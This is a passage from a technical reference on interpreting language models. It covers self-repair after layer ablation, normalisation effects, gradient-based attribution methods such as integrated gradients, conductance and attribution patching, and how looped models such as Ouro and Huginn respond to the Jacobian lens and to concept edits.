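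Late suppression also occurs in newer models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines models that count characters. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP sublayer of the second-to-last layer takes about 4% of probability away from the correct count, and the attention heads and MLP sublayer of the last layer take away a further 9% and 8%. Erasure may often be useful, for example in correcting overconfidence, but here it can override a correct intermediate answer.

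Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that dropout caused them, because this training method randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues guess that training itself might occasionally break a component and so favour networks that can compensate, but they did not test this.

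### Normalisation and erasing neurons

McGrath and colleagues removed whole sublayers and tested only factual prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several model families and tested the models on general text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They defined repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3.

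Repair partly offset the removal of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head with a positive contribution sometimes even raised the logit. An average such as 70% can therefore hide large differences between individual prompts.

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were repaired too, although this model has no attention or MLP sublayer after them. The cause is the final normalisation, which divides the stream by its size before the unembedding. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $\sigma$ is the size before removal and $\sigma'$ the size after it, and no other component responds, then

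$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose that the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. A 2% change in size has made up for 38% of the head's contribution, because it acts on the whole logit.

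Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets an average of about 30% of a head's direct contribution on the tokens where the head contributes most. They treat this only as a rough sign that the effect matters, because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100%. Their summary instead describes the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. In the example above, normalisation offsets 38% of the contribution but accounts for all of the repair.

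Later heads and MLP neurons do the rest of the repair. A few neurons often did much of it, usually by erasing less than they normally would. In Llama-7B, whose MLP sublayers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active neuron in the final MLP sublayer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases tested. But these neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

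Rushing and Nanda suggest that some repair follows from how models build up a prediction. Under what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, the current state serves as a guess, and each layer updates it to reduce the error. If one head fails to copy a name into the answer, the state still indicates that a name is needed, and a later head with the same ability can supply it. In GPT-2 small, backup heads started copying names when they received the state that the usual heads read. But heads that attend to the previous token, or to earlier repetitions of a pattern, did not appear to be repaired.

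### Repair in models of different sizes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured whether repair changes with model size. Their task was the one with two people in which the model has to supply the right name, and their score was the right name's lead over the wrong one, in logits. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name, removing a similar direct contribution from six Pythia models. Four of the results were:

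| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Drop in the lead | Share repaired | Drop with selected later heads held at their normal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The smallest model did slightly better after losing the heads, while the largest showed about two-thirds of the expected damage. For the last column, Gupta and colleagues prevented the main backup heads, and the heads that normally suppress the retrieved name, from responding to the loss. The damage then grew in every model, so these responses had been reducing it even at 12B. Larger models had less normal suppression to release, and the changes in their other heads had a smaller combined effect.

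Size alone doesn't determine how much a model repairs. Chinchilla 7B recovered about 70% at its middle layers, more than twice the share in the similarly sized Pythia-6.9B, but the Chinchilla experiment used a different task and removed whole attention sublayers. The Pythia models date from 2023, and Gupta and colleagues tested only one kind of templated sentence, but they found that the damage from compressing the retrieval heads also tended to increase with size in a second model family, OPT.

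### Is self-repair an artefact?

Ablation can combine internal values that no real input would produce. Models aren't trained to respond to such states, so what looks like repair might be an accident of the experiment. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was deliberate, but became more cautious when they found the effect of normalisation. That effect also depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, resample ablation of that head shortened the residual stream on 91%, and zero ablation shortened it on all of them.

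Some repair is therefore an artefact, but several results are hard to explain if all of it is. Gupta and colleagues also damaged heads by storing their weights with only 4 bits each, as engineers do to save memory. The heads were still running, although the researchers deliberately rounded the weights poorly. In Pythia-410M, the direct contribution of ten heads fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54.

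*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests the objection in a vision model by comparing ablations with changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the removed block computed. The size of the change did not explain the compensation, which depended on the block's content.

Layers also counteract one another when nothing has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the writes of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's write tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The next layer opposed the previous write more strongly when they doubled it. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in its direction, especially early in the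 network, though they warn that this may instead result from the unnatural state that removal puts the model in.

The opposition develops during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%. But it can't explain all self-repair, because Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2, whose later heads do compensate for missing ones.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent repair is a response that operates all the time. They gave Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false versions of the same statement, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the true-or-false judgement. Instead of deleting these neurons, they moved them gradually from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$) to their value for the opposite statement ($\lambda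 = -1$). The contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ then followed a nearly straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes 0.5 in the normal run, 1 when the signal is neutral and 1.5 when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who compared only the first two values might conclude that a backup had switched on, although the same rule produces all three values. A backup that activated only after a failure would instead stay at 0.5 until the signal fell below some threshold.

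Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those moved against the signal. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the responses at values in between. The researchers chose components whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for a model's other components. They also mainly studied one task, which had a one-word answer. Within that scope, the linear responses are good evidence against a separate emergency mechanism.

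They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate of roughly 30%. The two results are compatible because removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, while swapping a neuron's value for another naturally occurring value doesn't necessarily do so.

The evidence from newer models therefore supports a modest reading of self-repair. After an ablation, later layers change what they write, and these changes protect the output. But the later layers are probably not detecting and repairing damage, and are mostly doing their usual computation on a different input.

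### What self-repair does to a ranking

Compensation distorts a ranking of layers by ablation because it doesn't affect all depths equally. Suppose a middle layer contributes 4 to a logit and the last layer contributes 2. If later layers make up for 70% of the middle layer's contribution when it is deleted, the logit falls by only 1.2. Deleting the last layer lowers the logit by the full 2 (ignoring normalisation), because no later layer can compensate. The last layer then ranks higher, although it contributes half as much in the normal run.

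Early layers can rank high for a different reason. Their direct contribution to the logit is close to zero, so later layers have little to replace there, but ablating them deprives later layers of input they need. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) likewise finds that TabPFN 2.5, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, typically doesn't recover its performance after interventions on early layers, though it can after interventions on later ones. Self-repair may partly explain why language models tolerate the loss of a middle layer better than the loss of the first or last, as Lad and colleagues found.

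Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so a researcher who only wants to find those will still find them despite the distortion from partial repair. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified.

Removing several components together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time does not. In the invented example with the late MLP sublayer, deleting the first attention sublayer lowers the sum by 1.2. Deleting the later one lowers it by 0.5, if the MLP sublayer responds only to the first. Deleting both leaves only the −1 from the MLP sublayer, so the sum falls from 2.5 to −1. This drop of 3.5 is about twice the 1.7 obtained by adding the separate drops.

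## Dividing an output among layers with gradients

Methods based on gradients can divide an output exactly while including indirect effects. Direct contributions leave out those effects, and deleting layers one at a time counts some routes through the network twice. When gradient methods are applied to whole layers, however, the exact division gives every depth the same total, so it can't rank the depths by influence.

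### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when some value changes very slightly. In the three-layer network from the start of this reference, the writes are $A = x$, $B = 3A$ and $C = 2$, and the output is their sum. Raising $A$ by 0.01 raises $B$ by 0.03, so the output rises by 0.04 and the gradient with respect to $A$ is 4. The gradient with respect to $B$ or $C$ is 1. At $x = 1$, multiplying each write by its gradient gives 4, 3 and 2, the same numbers we get by deleting the layers one at a time. A computer can calculate all the gradients in one backward pass, which works from the output back to the input.

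The numbers match because this network responds linearly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a simple case in which a gradient fails:

$$F(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat, which researchers call saturation. Changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, which suggests that $x$ doesn't matter.

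Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a whole path instead of taking it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$, and the share of input number $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the score to be explained, such as one logit, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output.

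The shares always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so they explain how the output differs from the baseline's output, not the whole output. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image or an all-zero text vector as the baseline and checking that the network's score for it is near zero. They approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. For example, an output might equal the smaller of two inputs, with the first rising from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

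### Why every depth has the same total

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to units inside a network. The conductance of a unit $y$ is the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that passes through it:

$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The factor $\partial y/\partial x_i$ measures how the unit responds to input $i$, and $\partial F/\partial y$ how the output responds to the unit, both at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this equals a simpler calculation. The researcher moves from the baseline to the input in $n$ small steps, multiplies the unit's change at each step by the output's gradient there, and adds up the results:

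$$\text{Cond}^{y}(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\Big|_{k}\,(y_k - y_{k-1})$$

where $y_k$ is the unit's value after step $k$.

The conductances of all the units in any one layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Everything that reaches the output from the input has to pass through the complete state at each depth, much as the same amount of water passes through every cross-section of a pipe. In the three-layer network, a baseline of $x = 0$ gives an output of 2 and an input of $x = 1$ gives 6, so the total to divide is 4:

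| State after | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 1 | 3 | – | 4 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

After layer 1, $A$ gets all the credit, including the credit for what layer 2 computes from it, but after layer 2 the credit for that computation goes to $B$. Layer 3 gets no credit because it writes 2 for both inputs, so its 2 is already in the baseline's output.

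A researcher can still compare units or token positions at one depth, or the writes of different layers. To compare writes, the researcher must again choose between direct and total effects. The direct effects, measured in the final state, give the three writes scores of 1, 3 and 0, so layer 2 ranks first. The total effects, measured where each layer produces its write and including the responses of later layers, give scores of 4, 3 and 0, so layer 1 ranks first. The total-effect scores add up to 7 instead of 4 because of the same double counting that occurs with separate deletions.

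Layers can also be validly compared by how their equal totals are spread. Melander and colleagues found that in deeper layers of ResNet-50, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels and formed more varied patterns across classes.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested individual filters in an Inception network, an image classifier with 5,484 filters in the layers studied. On 100 ImageNet photographs, removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters was enough to change the predicted class. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in score after removing a single filter. The product of gradient and activation, a simpler measure, had a higher correlation of 0.92, but they point out that the test favours it because removing one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient.

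Shrikumar and colleagues simultaneously removed the 10% of neurons that had changed most in each of two layers of an MNIST classifier. Conductance predicted the combined effect no better than a single gradient did. Completeness guarantees the correct sum only for a whole layer.

### Conductance at each word position

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh used conductance to find which positions in a text matter at each layer (*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, 2026). They studied GPT-2 (12 layers) and GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B (32 layers each). They moved a ten-word window through a text one word at a time and scored the logit of the token the model predicted next. They left out words near the ends of the text, so every remaining word appeared once at each of the ten positions and differences between positions couldn't come from different words.

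Within each layer, they divided every token's score by the sum for that layer:

$$\widetilde{\text{Cond}}_l(s) = \frac{\text{Cond}_l(s)}{\sum_{s'} \text{Cond}_l(s')}$$

where $s$ is a token, $l$ is a layer, and $s'$ runs over all the tokens in the window. Each layer's shares add up to 1, so they show how a layer's total is distributed over the text but not how much the layer matters.

In all four models, the share of the last two words rose with depth. It was about 30–40% in the early layers, compared with 20% under an even distribution, and in the final layer nearly everything fell on the last position. The first two words exceeded an even share by less, mostly in early layers, where they had more than 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo.

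The value at the final layer is guaranteed by the model's design, because the model computes its prediction from the last token's final state alone. The rise before that layer is more informative, and it fits the patching experiments, in which changing a word in the question had less effect at later layers while changing the final token had a greater effect.

Late layers can still use earlier words when the last position has a high share. The published formula assigns each layer's conductance to the input tokens, but if it covered a layer's whole state, it would give the same profile at every depth, for the same reason that the totals are equal. The reported profiles differ, so they presumably describe the internal states at each position. By the late layers, the state at the last position contains information from the whole window, as Rahimi and colleagues suggest.

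The profiles for eight texts and a version of one story with its words in random order correlated above 0.99. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the bias is intrinsic to the architecture, but they tested only trained models, so training could be responsible. High correlations are also easy to get when every profile has the same large peak at the end.

They also identified, for each word at each position, the layer that gave it the highest share. This was most often an early layer, but that doesn't show that early layers matter more, because the comparison uses shares. Suppose an early layer gives 10% to each of ten positions and a late layer gives 100% to the last. The early layer has the highest share at nine of the ten positions, although both layers have the same total.

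Early layers reportedly had the largest share most often, even at the last position. This is hard to reconcile with the final layer assigning nearly 100% to that position, unless negative scores elsewhere pushed some early layers' shares above 100%.

Early layers also gave content words such as nouns and verbs more weight than function words such as "the" and "of", but the difference shrank with depth. It must disappear in the final layer, because each word occupies the last position in one of every ten windows, so its average share in that layer is always one tenth.

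### Estimating patches from one gradient

Integrated gradients needs many gradient calculations. Attribution patching uses one, as a cheap estimate of what activation patching would find. Testing every component by activation patching takes a separate run for each, and a text of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give the estimate for a component $n$ as

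$$\hat{I}(n) = \bigl(n(x_{\text{noise}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\bigr)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{\text{clean}}$$

The bracket is the difference between the component's values on the corrupted and clean inputs, and the gradient of the score $\mathcal{L}$ is computed in the clean run. Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component. In the three-layer network, with clean input $x = 1$ and corrupted input $x = 0$, the estimates are −4, −3 and 0, which are exact because the network is linear.

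Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the method misses important components. One is saturation in attention. Suppose a head splits its weight between two tokens, and one token's score is 10 higher, so the softmax gives it a weight of 99.995%. A patch that lowers that score by 12 cuts the weight to about 12%. But the softmax curve is almost flat at the starting point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05 percentage points.

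The other is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component's direct effect is 5 and its indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. An estimate of −4.95 for the indirect effect is only 10% off, but it reduces the estimated total to 0.05. Self-repair produces these opposing effects, so attribution patching may overlook components that later layers largely compensate for.

Kramár and colleagues dealt with saturation by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They dealt with cancellation by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes an extra backward pass per layer. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B that this second fix most clearly recovered, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects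 cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

They tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the runs needed to find the most influential components and confirm them by real patching. Even the uncorrected version beat every alternative they tried, and the corrections reduced the number of missed components. Overestimates did little harm, since real patching corrected them, but an underestimated component might never get checked.

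### How accurate the estimates are

The errors were larger and less predictable in newer tests. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with real patches in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They attribute most of the error to curvature, which is the change in the gradient as the component moves towards its new value. If the score is $a^2$ and a patch moves $a$ from 1 to 3, the score rises by 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimated rise is only $2 \times 2 = 4$. Adding a term for the curvature supplies the missing 4.

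In real networks, the relevant curvature came mainly from the later layers' response, not from the patched component itself. Correcting for the component's own curvature made the estimates far worse. These are the average errors for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Task | Model | One gradient | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps |
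|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the right name | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Completing a fact | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction barely helped on factual prompts. Adding up gradients along the path of a patch should give the patch's exact effect if there are enough steps, but ten steps of integrated gradients still left errors of 32–64% on these prompts in three smaller models. Either the output changes too abruptly along the path for ten steps to capture, or much of the error has a cause other than curvature.

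*When Attribution Patching Lies* describes a head in layer 4 of GPT-2 that ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching's estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. Their errors on one set of prompts were similar to those on another, so researchers can use a few real patches to correct later estimates.

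When comparing early and late layers, an error that varies with depth would matter more than one that is the same at every layer. Estimates for early layers might be worse because more nonlinear layers follow them. Zhang and Wang found some support for this in GPT-2, where curvature was least stable in the first layer and became steadily more stable towards the last. They found no clear trend in Gemma-2-2B, and in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the largest errors on the name task were in layers 11–15.

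The opposite pattern appears in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the estimated effect of each layer with the effect measured by patching and found no significant correlation (0.09). For most kinds of change to the instruction, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones, so a ranking based on them would have understated the late layers' influence. For changes to directions, the method predicted the largest positive effect of all, but the measured effect was negative.

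*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed normalisation from GPT-2 small and fine-tuned the model to work without it. Gradient estimates of the effect of patching the residual stream at different layers and tokens were no more accurate in this model than in one that had kept its normalisation. Normalisation had seemed a likely cause of the errors in these estimates because it makes every contribution depend on the size of the whole state.

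Kramár and colleagues tested only small components, such as neurons and parts of attention heads, and cite a suspicion that the method does worse on whole layers, where a patch makes a larger change. Researchers also need the method least for whole layers, because patching each layer's write at one token of an 80-layer model takes only 80 runs per pair of prompts, so they can usually measure the effects directly. The number of runs becomes a problem again when they want a separate result for every token of a long text.

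## Looped models, which run the same layers several times

All the models so far run each layer once, so an early layer is also an early step in the computation. This is not true of recurrent models, which run the same weights repeatedly. If a model runs a block of 48 layers four times, layer 3 runs at steps 3, 51, 99 and 147 of 192, so its weights are neither early nor late. For these models, "early" and "late" describe iterations, the successive runs of the block.

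### How influence fades in a recurrent network

The simplest recurrent network has one layer, which runs once for each token of a text. At step $t$ it combines the new input $x_t$ with the state from the previous step:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The effect of a small change at step $k$ on the state at a later step $T$ is the product of the effects of all the steps in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{T-1}}{\partial h_{T-2}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{k+1}}{\partial h_k}$$

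Each factor is a Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. After 50 steps, a change shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size if every step multiplies it by 0.9, and grows about 117-fold if every step multiplies it by 1.1. Raghu and colleagues found the same kind of exponential growth with depth in plain image classifiers.

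Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Recurrent Transformer* that information in a classical recurrent network can travel between distant tokens only through the chain of states between them. Training signals travel along the same chain, so they can also vanish or explode. Attention avoids this problem by linking any two tokens directly. In Mamba, a newer family of recurrent language models, the input affects how much of the old state each step keeps. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found that they could still read earlier content from this state as Mamba models processed more of a text.

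In a looped language model, the chain runs over iterations instead of tokens. Many looped models also feed in the original input again at every iteration, which changes what lasts. Suppose that the state is a single number and the rule is

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x$$

With $x = 1$, the state approaches 2 from any starting value. If we add 1 to the state, 0.25 of the change is left after two more iterations and about 0.06 after four. But if we change $x$ to 3, the state moves towards 6 and stays there. The final state therefore depends very little on the early states and mostly on the input, which affects every iteration.

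### Routes back to the early layers

In a single pass through an ordinary transformer, early layers cannot use anything that late layers compute. Language models make this possible by feeding the tokens they emit back in as input, looping a block of layers, or passing internal states back directly.

When a model writes out its reasoning, its late layers influence its early ones through each token it writes. Each token carries little information, but changing one word may alter everything the model writes afterwards.

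Looped models do their intermediate steps without turning them into words. At each token, the whole state passes from the last layer of the block back to the first. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs. In a carry loop, such as Ouro, the prompt enters once and afterwards exists only in the state. In a re-read loop, such as Huginn, the state starts as random numbers and the model receives the prompt again at every iteration.

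The order of the repetitions also matters. Most looped models run layers 1, 2, 3 and then 1, 2, 3 again. The Loopie models, introduced by Gao, Chen and colleagues in *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), run 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 instead, so their early layers run only early. They trained a 6-billion-parameter model both ways. Repeating each layer in place gave slightly worse results at first but better ones after about 1.2 trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest that one set of weights may be poorly suited to doing both early and late work, though they say that existing evidence doesn't establish this.

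The Recurrent Transformer doesn't pass information back as far. Each layer attends to its own outputs at earlier tokens, whereas a layer in an ordinary transformer attends to its inputs. At the current token, the layer still attends to its input because it hasn't computed its output yet. The last layer can therefore influence itself at later tokens, unlike in an ordinary transformer, but it still can't influence layer 1.

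Oncescu and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters. A 6-layer Recurrent Transformer reached a loss of 2.860, compared with 2.892 for an ordinary transformer with 24 narrower layers. Recurrence within a layer evidently replaced some of the depth. However, each recurrent layer has to process the tokens in order during training, which ordinary transformers avoid. The researchers made this faster by reorganising how the computer reads its memory.

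ReFlux, a method from Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Write Back the Δ*, sends late results to earlier layers of a model that has already finished training. An earlier method, Recirculation, copied back the whole state of a deeper layer. But that state also contains everything the earlier layer already had, so Ye and colleagues copy back only the difference, $\Delta = z_s - z_d$, where $z_s$ is the deeper state and $z_d$ the earlier one. In a residual network this is the sum of the writes in between. They compared the options in Gemma3-4B, sending information from layer 18 to layer 9:

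| What they added at layer 9 | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.69 |
| The state at layer 9 again | 23.90 |
| The whole state at layer 18 | 22.79 |
| Only the difference | 21.86 |

The layers between 9 and 18 therefore compute something that would have been useful at layer 9. Ye and colleagues chose the pair of layers that worked best, so a typical pair would show a smaller gain. When they trained a small component to choose the routes for each text, accuracy on reasoning tests rose by 2.1–2.3 points on average, and by 4.7 points on multi-step questions. Biran and colleagues had also corrected errors on such questions by copying late states back to earlier layers.

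### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens often fails in early layers, because later layers have yet to translate their results into a form that the unembedding can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, which takes account of this translation. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, define it as

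$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right], \qquad \text{readout} = \text{unembed}(J_v h_v)$$

Here $h_v$ is the state at the layer to be read and $h_t$ is the state at a later target layer, usually the last. Because the average covers many texts, the readout describes what a state tends to make the model output across contexts rather than in a single one (*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, 2026).

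In the earlier example of a stream with two numbers, an early layer wrote (0, 3), and only a later layer turned this into "baseball". The logit lens gives "baseball" a score of 0. If the later layer adds the second number to the first, the Jacobian lens gives a score of 3 because it includes that step.

The lens also gives a direction for each word, which researchers can use to edit a state. Removing the part of the state along the "Italy" direction should remove that concept, and replacing it with the "Spain" direction should change the concept from Italy to Spain. Gurnee and colleagues found a band of middle layers in which the readouts made sense and such edits changed the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the readable band in Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers about 38–92% of the depth. In later layers, the readouts show little except the upcoming output.

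Gurnee and colleagues compare this band to a global workspace, which in theories of consciousness is a place where the brain makes selected information widely available. Wang and Reid use the term only for a function and make no claim about consciousness.

The strong effect of edits in the middle is compatible with the finding that most models tolerate the loss of any one middle layer. Deleting a layer removes one write, whereas these edits usually change the state at every layer in the band and at every token. They therefore counteract any layer within the band that would restore the original concept.

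### Ouro and the Italy test

Wang and Reid applied the lens to two looped models and, for comparison, an ordinary one:

| Model | Layers | Layer runs per token | What training scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64, each run once | 64 | The final output |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48, run 4 times | 192 | The output at the end of every loop |
| Huginn-0125 | 2, then 4 run 16 times, then 2 | 68 | The final output, after a varying number of iterations |

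A separate lens matrix was fitted to each run of each layer. Comparing these matrices for Ouro shows whether a run's influence depends on its weights or on its timing. The matrices for influence on the final output became less similar the further apart two runs were, and the similarity did not rise again for runs 48 steps apart, which use the same weights. The matrices for influence on the end of a run's own loop were much more alike for the same position in different loops (an average cosine of 0.885) than for random pairs (0.555). A layer therefore has a similar effect within every loop, but its effect on the final output depends on when it runs.

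The Italy test uses the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...". The model has to identify Italy, which the prompt doesn't name. In Ouro's first loop, the lens showed only words such as "boots" and "footwear". From the second loop on, it showed "Italy".

Wang and Reid then asked whether the lens could carry this concept from one depth to another:

| From and to | Layer runs apart | Does "Italy" arrive? |
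|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle band to a later target | 39 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle band to the end of the same loop | 11–23 | Yes |
| Ouro, band of loop 2 to band of loop 3 | 32–60 | No |

Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which requires the state at the end of each loop to be directly readable as a prediction. Each loop turns its results into that form, and the next loop has to rebuild its internal concepts. Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because the concept persisted over a similar distance in Qwen.

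The test shows only that an average linear map cannot carry the concept across the boundary, though they describe the concept as destroyed there. Ouro receives the prompt only once, so the information loop 3 uses to recover Italy must cross the boundary in some form. The result also comes from a single riddle.

### Does an edit have to last through every loop?

The editing experiments test this rebuilding more directly. Wang and Reid gave the models questions whose answer depends on a concept, switched the concept, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For example, switching France to Canada in a question about capitals should change the answer to Ottawa. The switch worked in 42% of 192 trials in Qwen and in 38% in Ouro when they maintained it through loops 2, 3 and 4. When they made the switch in only one loop, it worked in 21% of trials for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for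 loop 4.

Edits in early and late loops failed for different reasons. When edits made only in loop 2 failed, it was because later loops undid them. In these trials, the new answer's median rank fell from 7 at the end of loop 2 to 44 at the end of loop 4, and the original answer returned to first place. No later loop could undo an edit made only in loop 4, but the original answer was already in first place when that loop began, and the edit raised the new answer only to a median rank of 11.

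The need to keep up an edit depends on the concept, as these counts of successful switches show (there were 48 trials of each type):

| Loops edited | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

For countries, editing one loop worked almost as well as editing three, so the evidence that an edit must span every remaining loop comes from months and animals. Wang and Reid point out that the directions for different countries are well separated, with an average cosine of 0.36, compared with 0.67 for months. This can't fully explain the result, because the average for animals is similar to that for countries, at 0.39.

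Ouro's later loops can restore a narrow piece of missing content, but not most of what the lens can read. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for the concept in the question during loop 2 only, the model still answered all 42 questions correctly. It answered 30 correctly when they removed that direction in loops 2 to 4, and 32 when they removed it in the last loop alone. When they removed the ten directions that best described the state, in loop 2 only, it answered 6 correctly, compared with 37 when they removed ten random directions in all three loops. A researcher who removed one direction at a time would therefore underestimate how much the final answer depends on loop 2.

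### Why Huginn forgets an edit

In Huginn, a concept stays readable once it appears. For the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Wang and Reid could read "Tokyo" from the second or third iteration to the sixteenth and last. They needed several lenses with different targets, because each lens worked only for the one or two iterations before its target.

Edits also have little effect on the answer unless they are made near the end. Switching a concept in the last stretch of iterations changed the answer in 25 of 192 trials, the same number as switching it in all of the last three stretches. Switching it only in the stretch before the last changed the answer in 5. These counts are low partly because Huginn is a weaker model, which answered only 44% of the unedited questions correctly.

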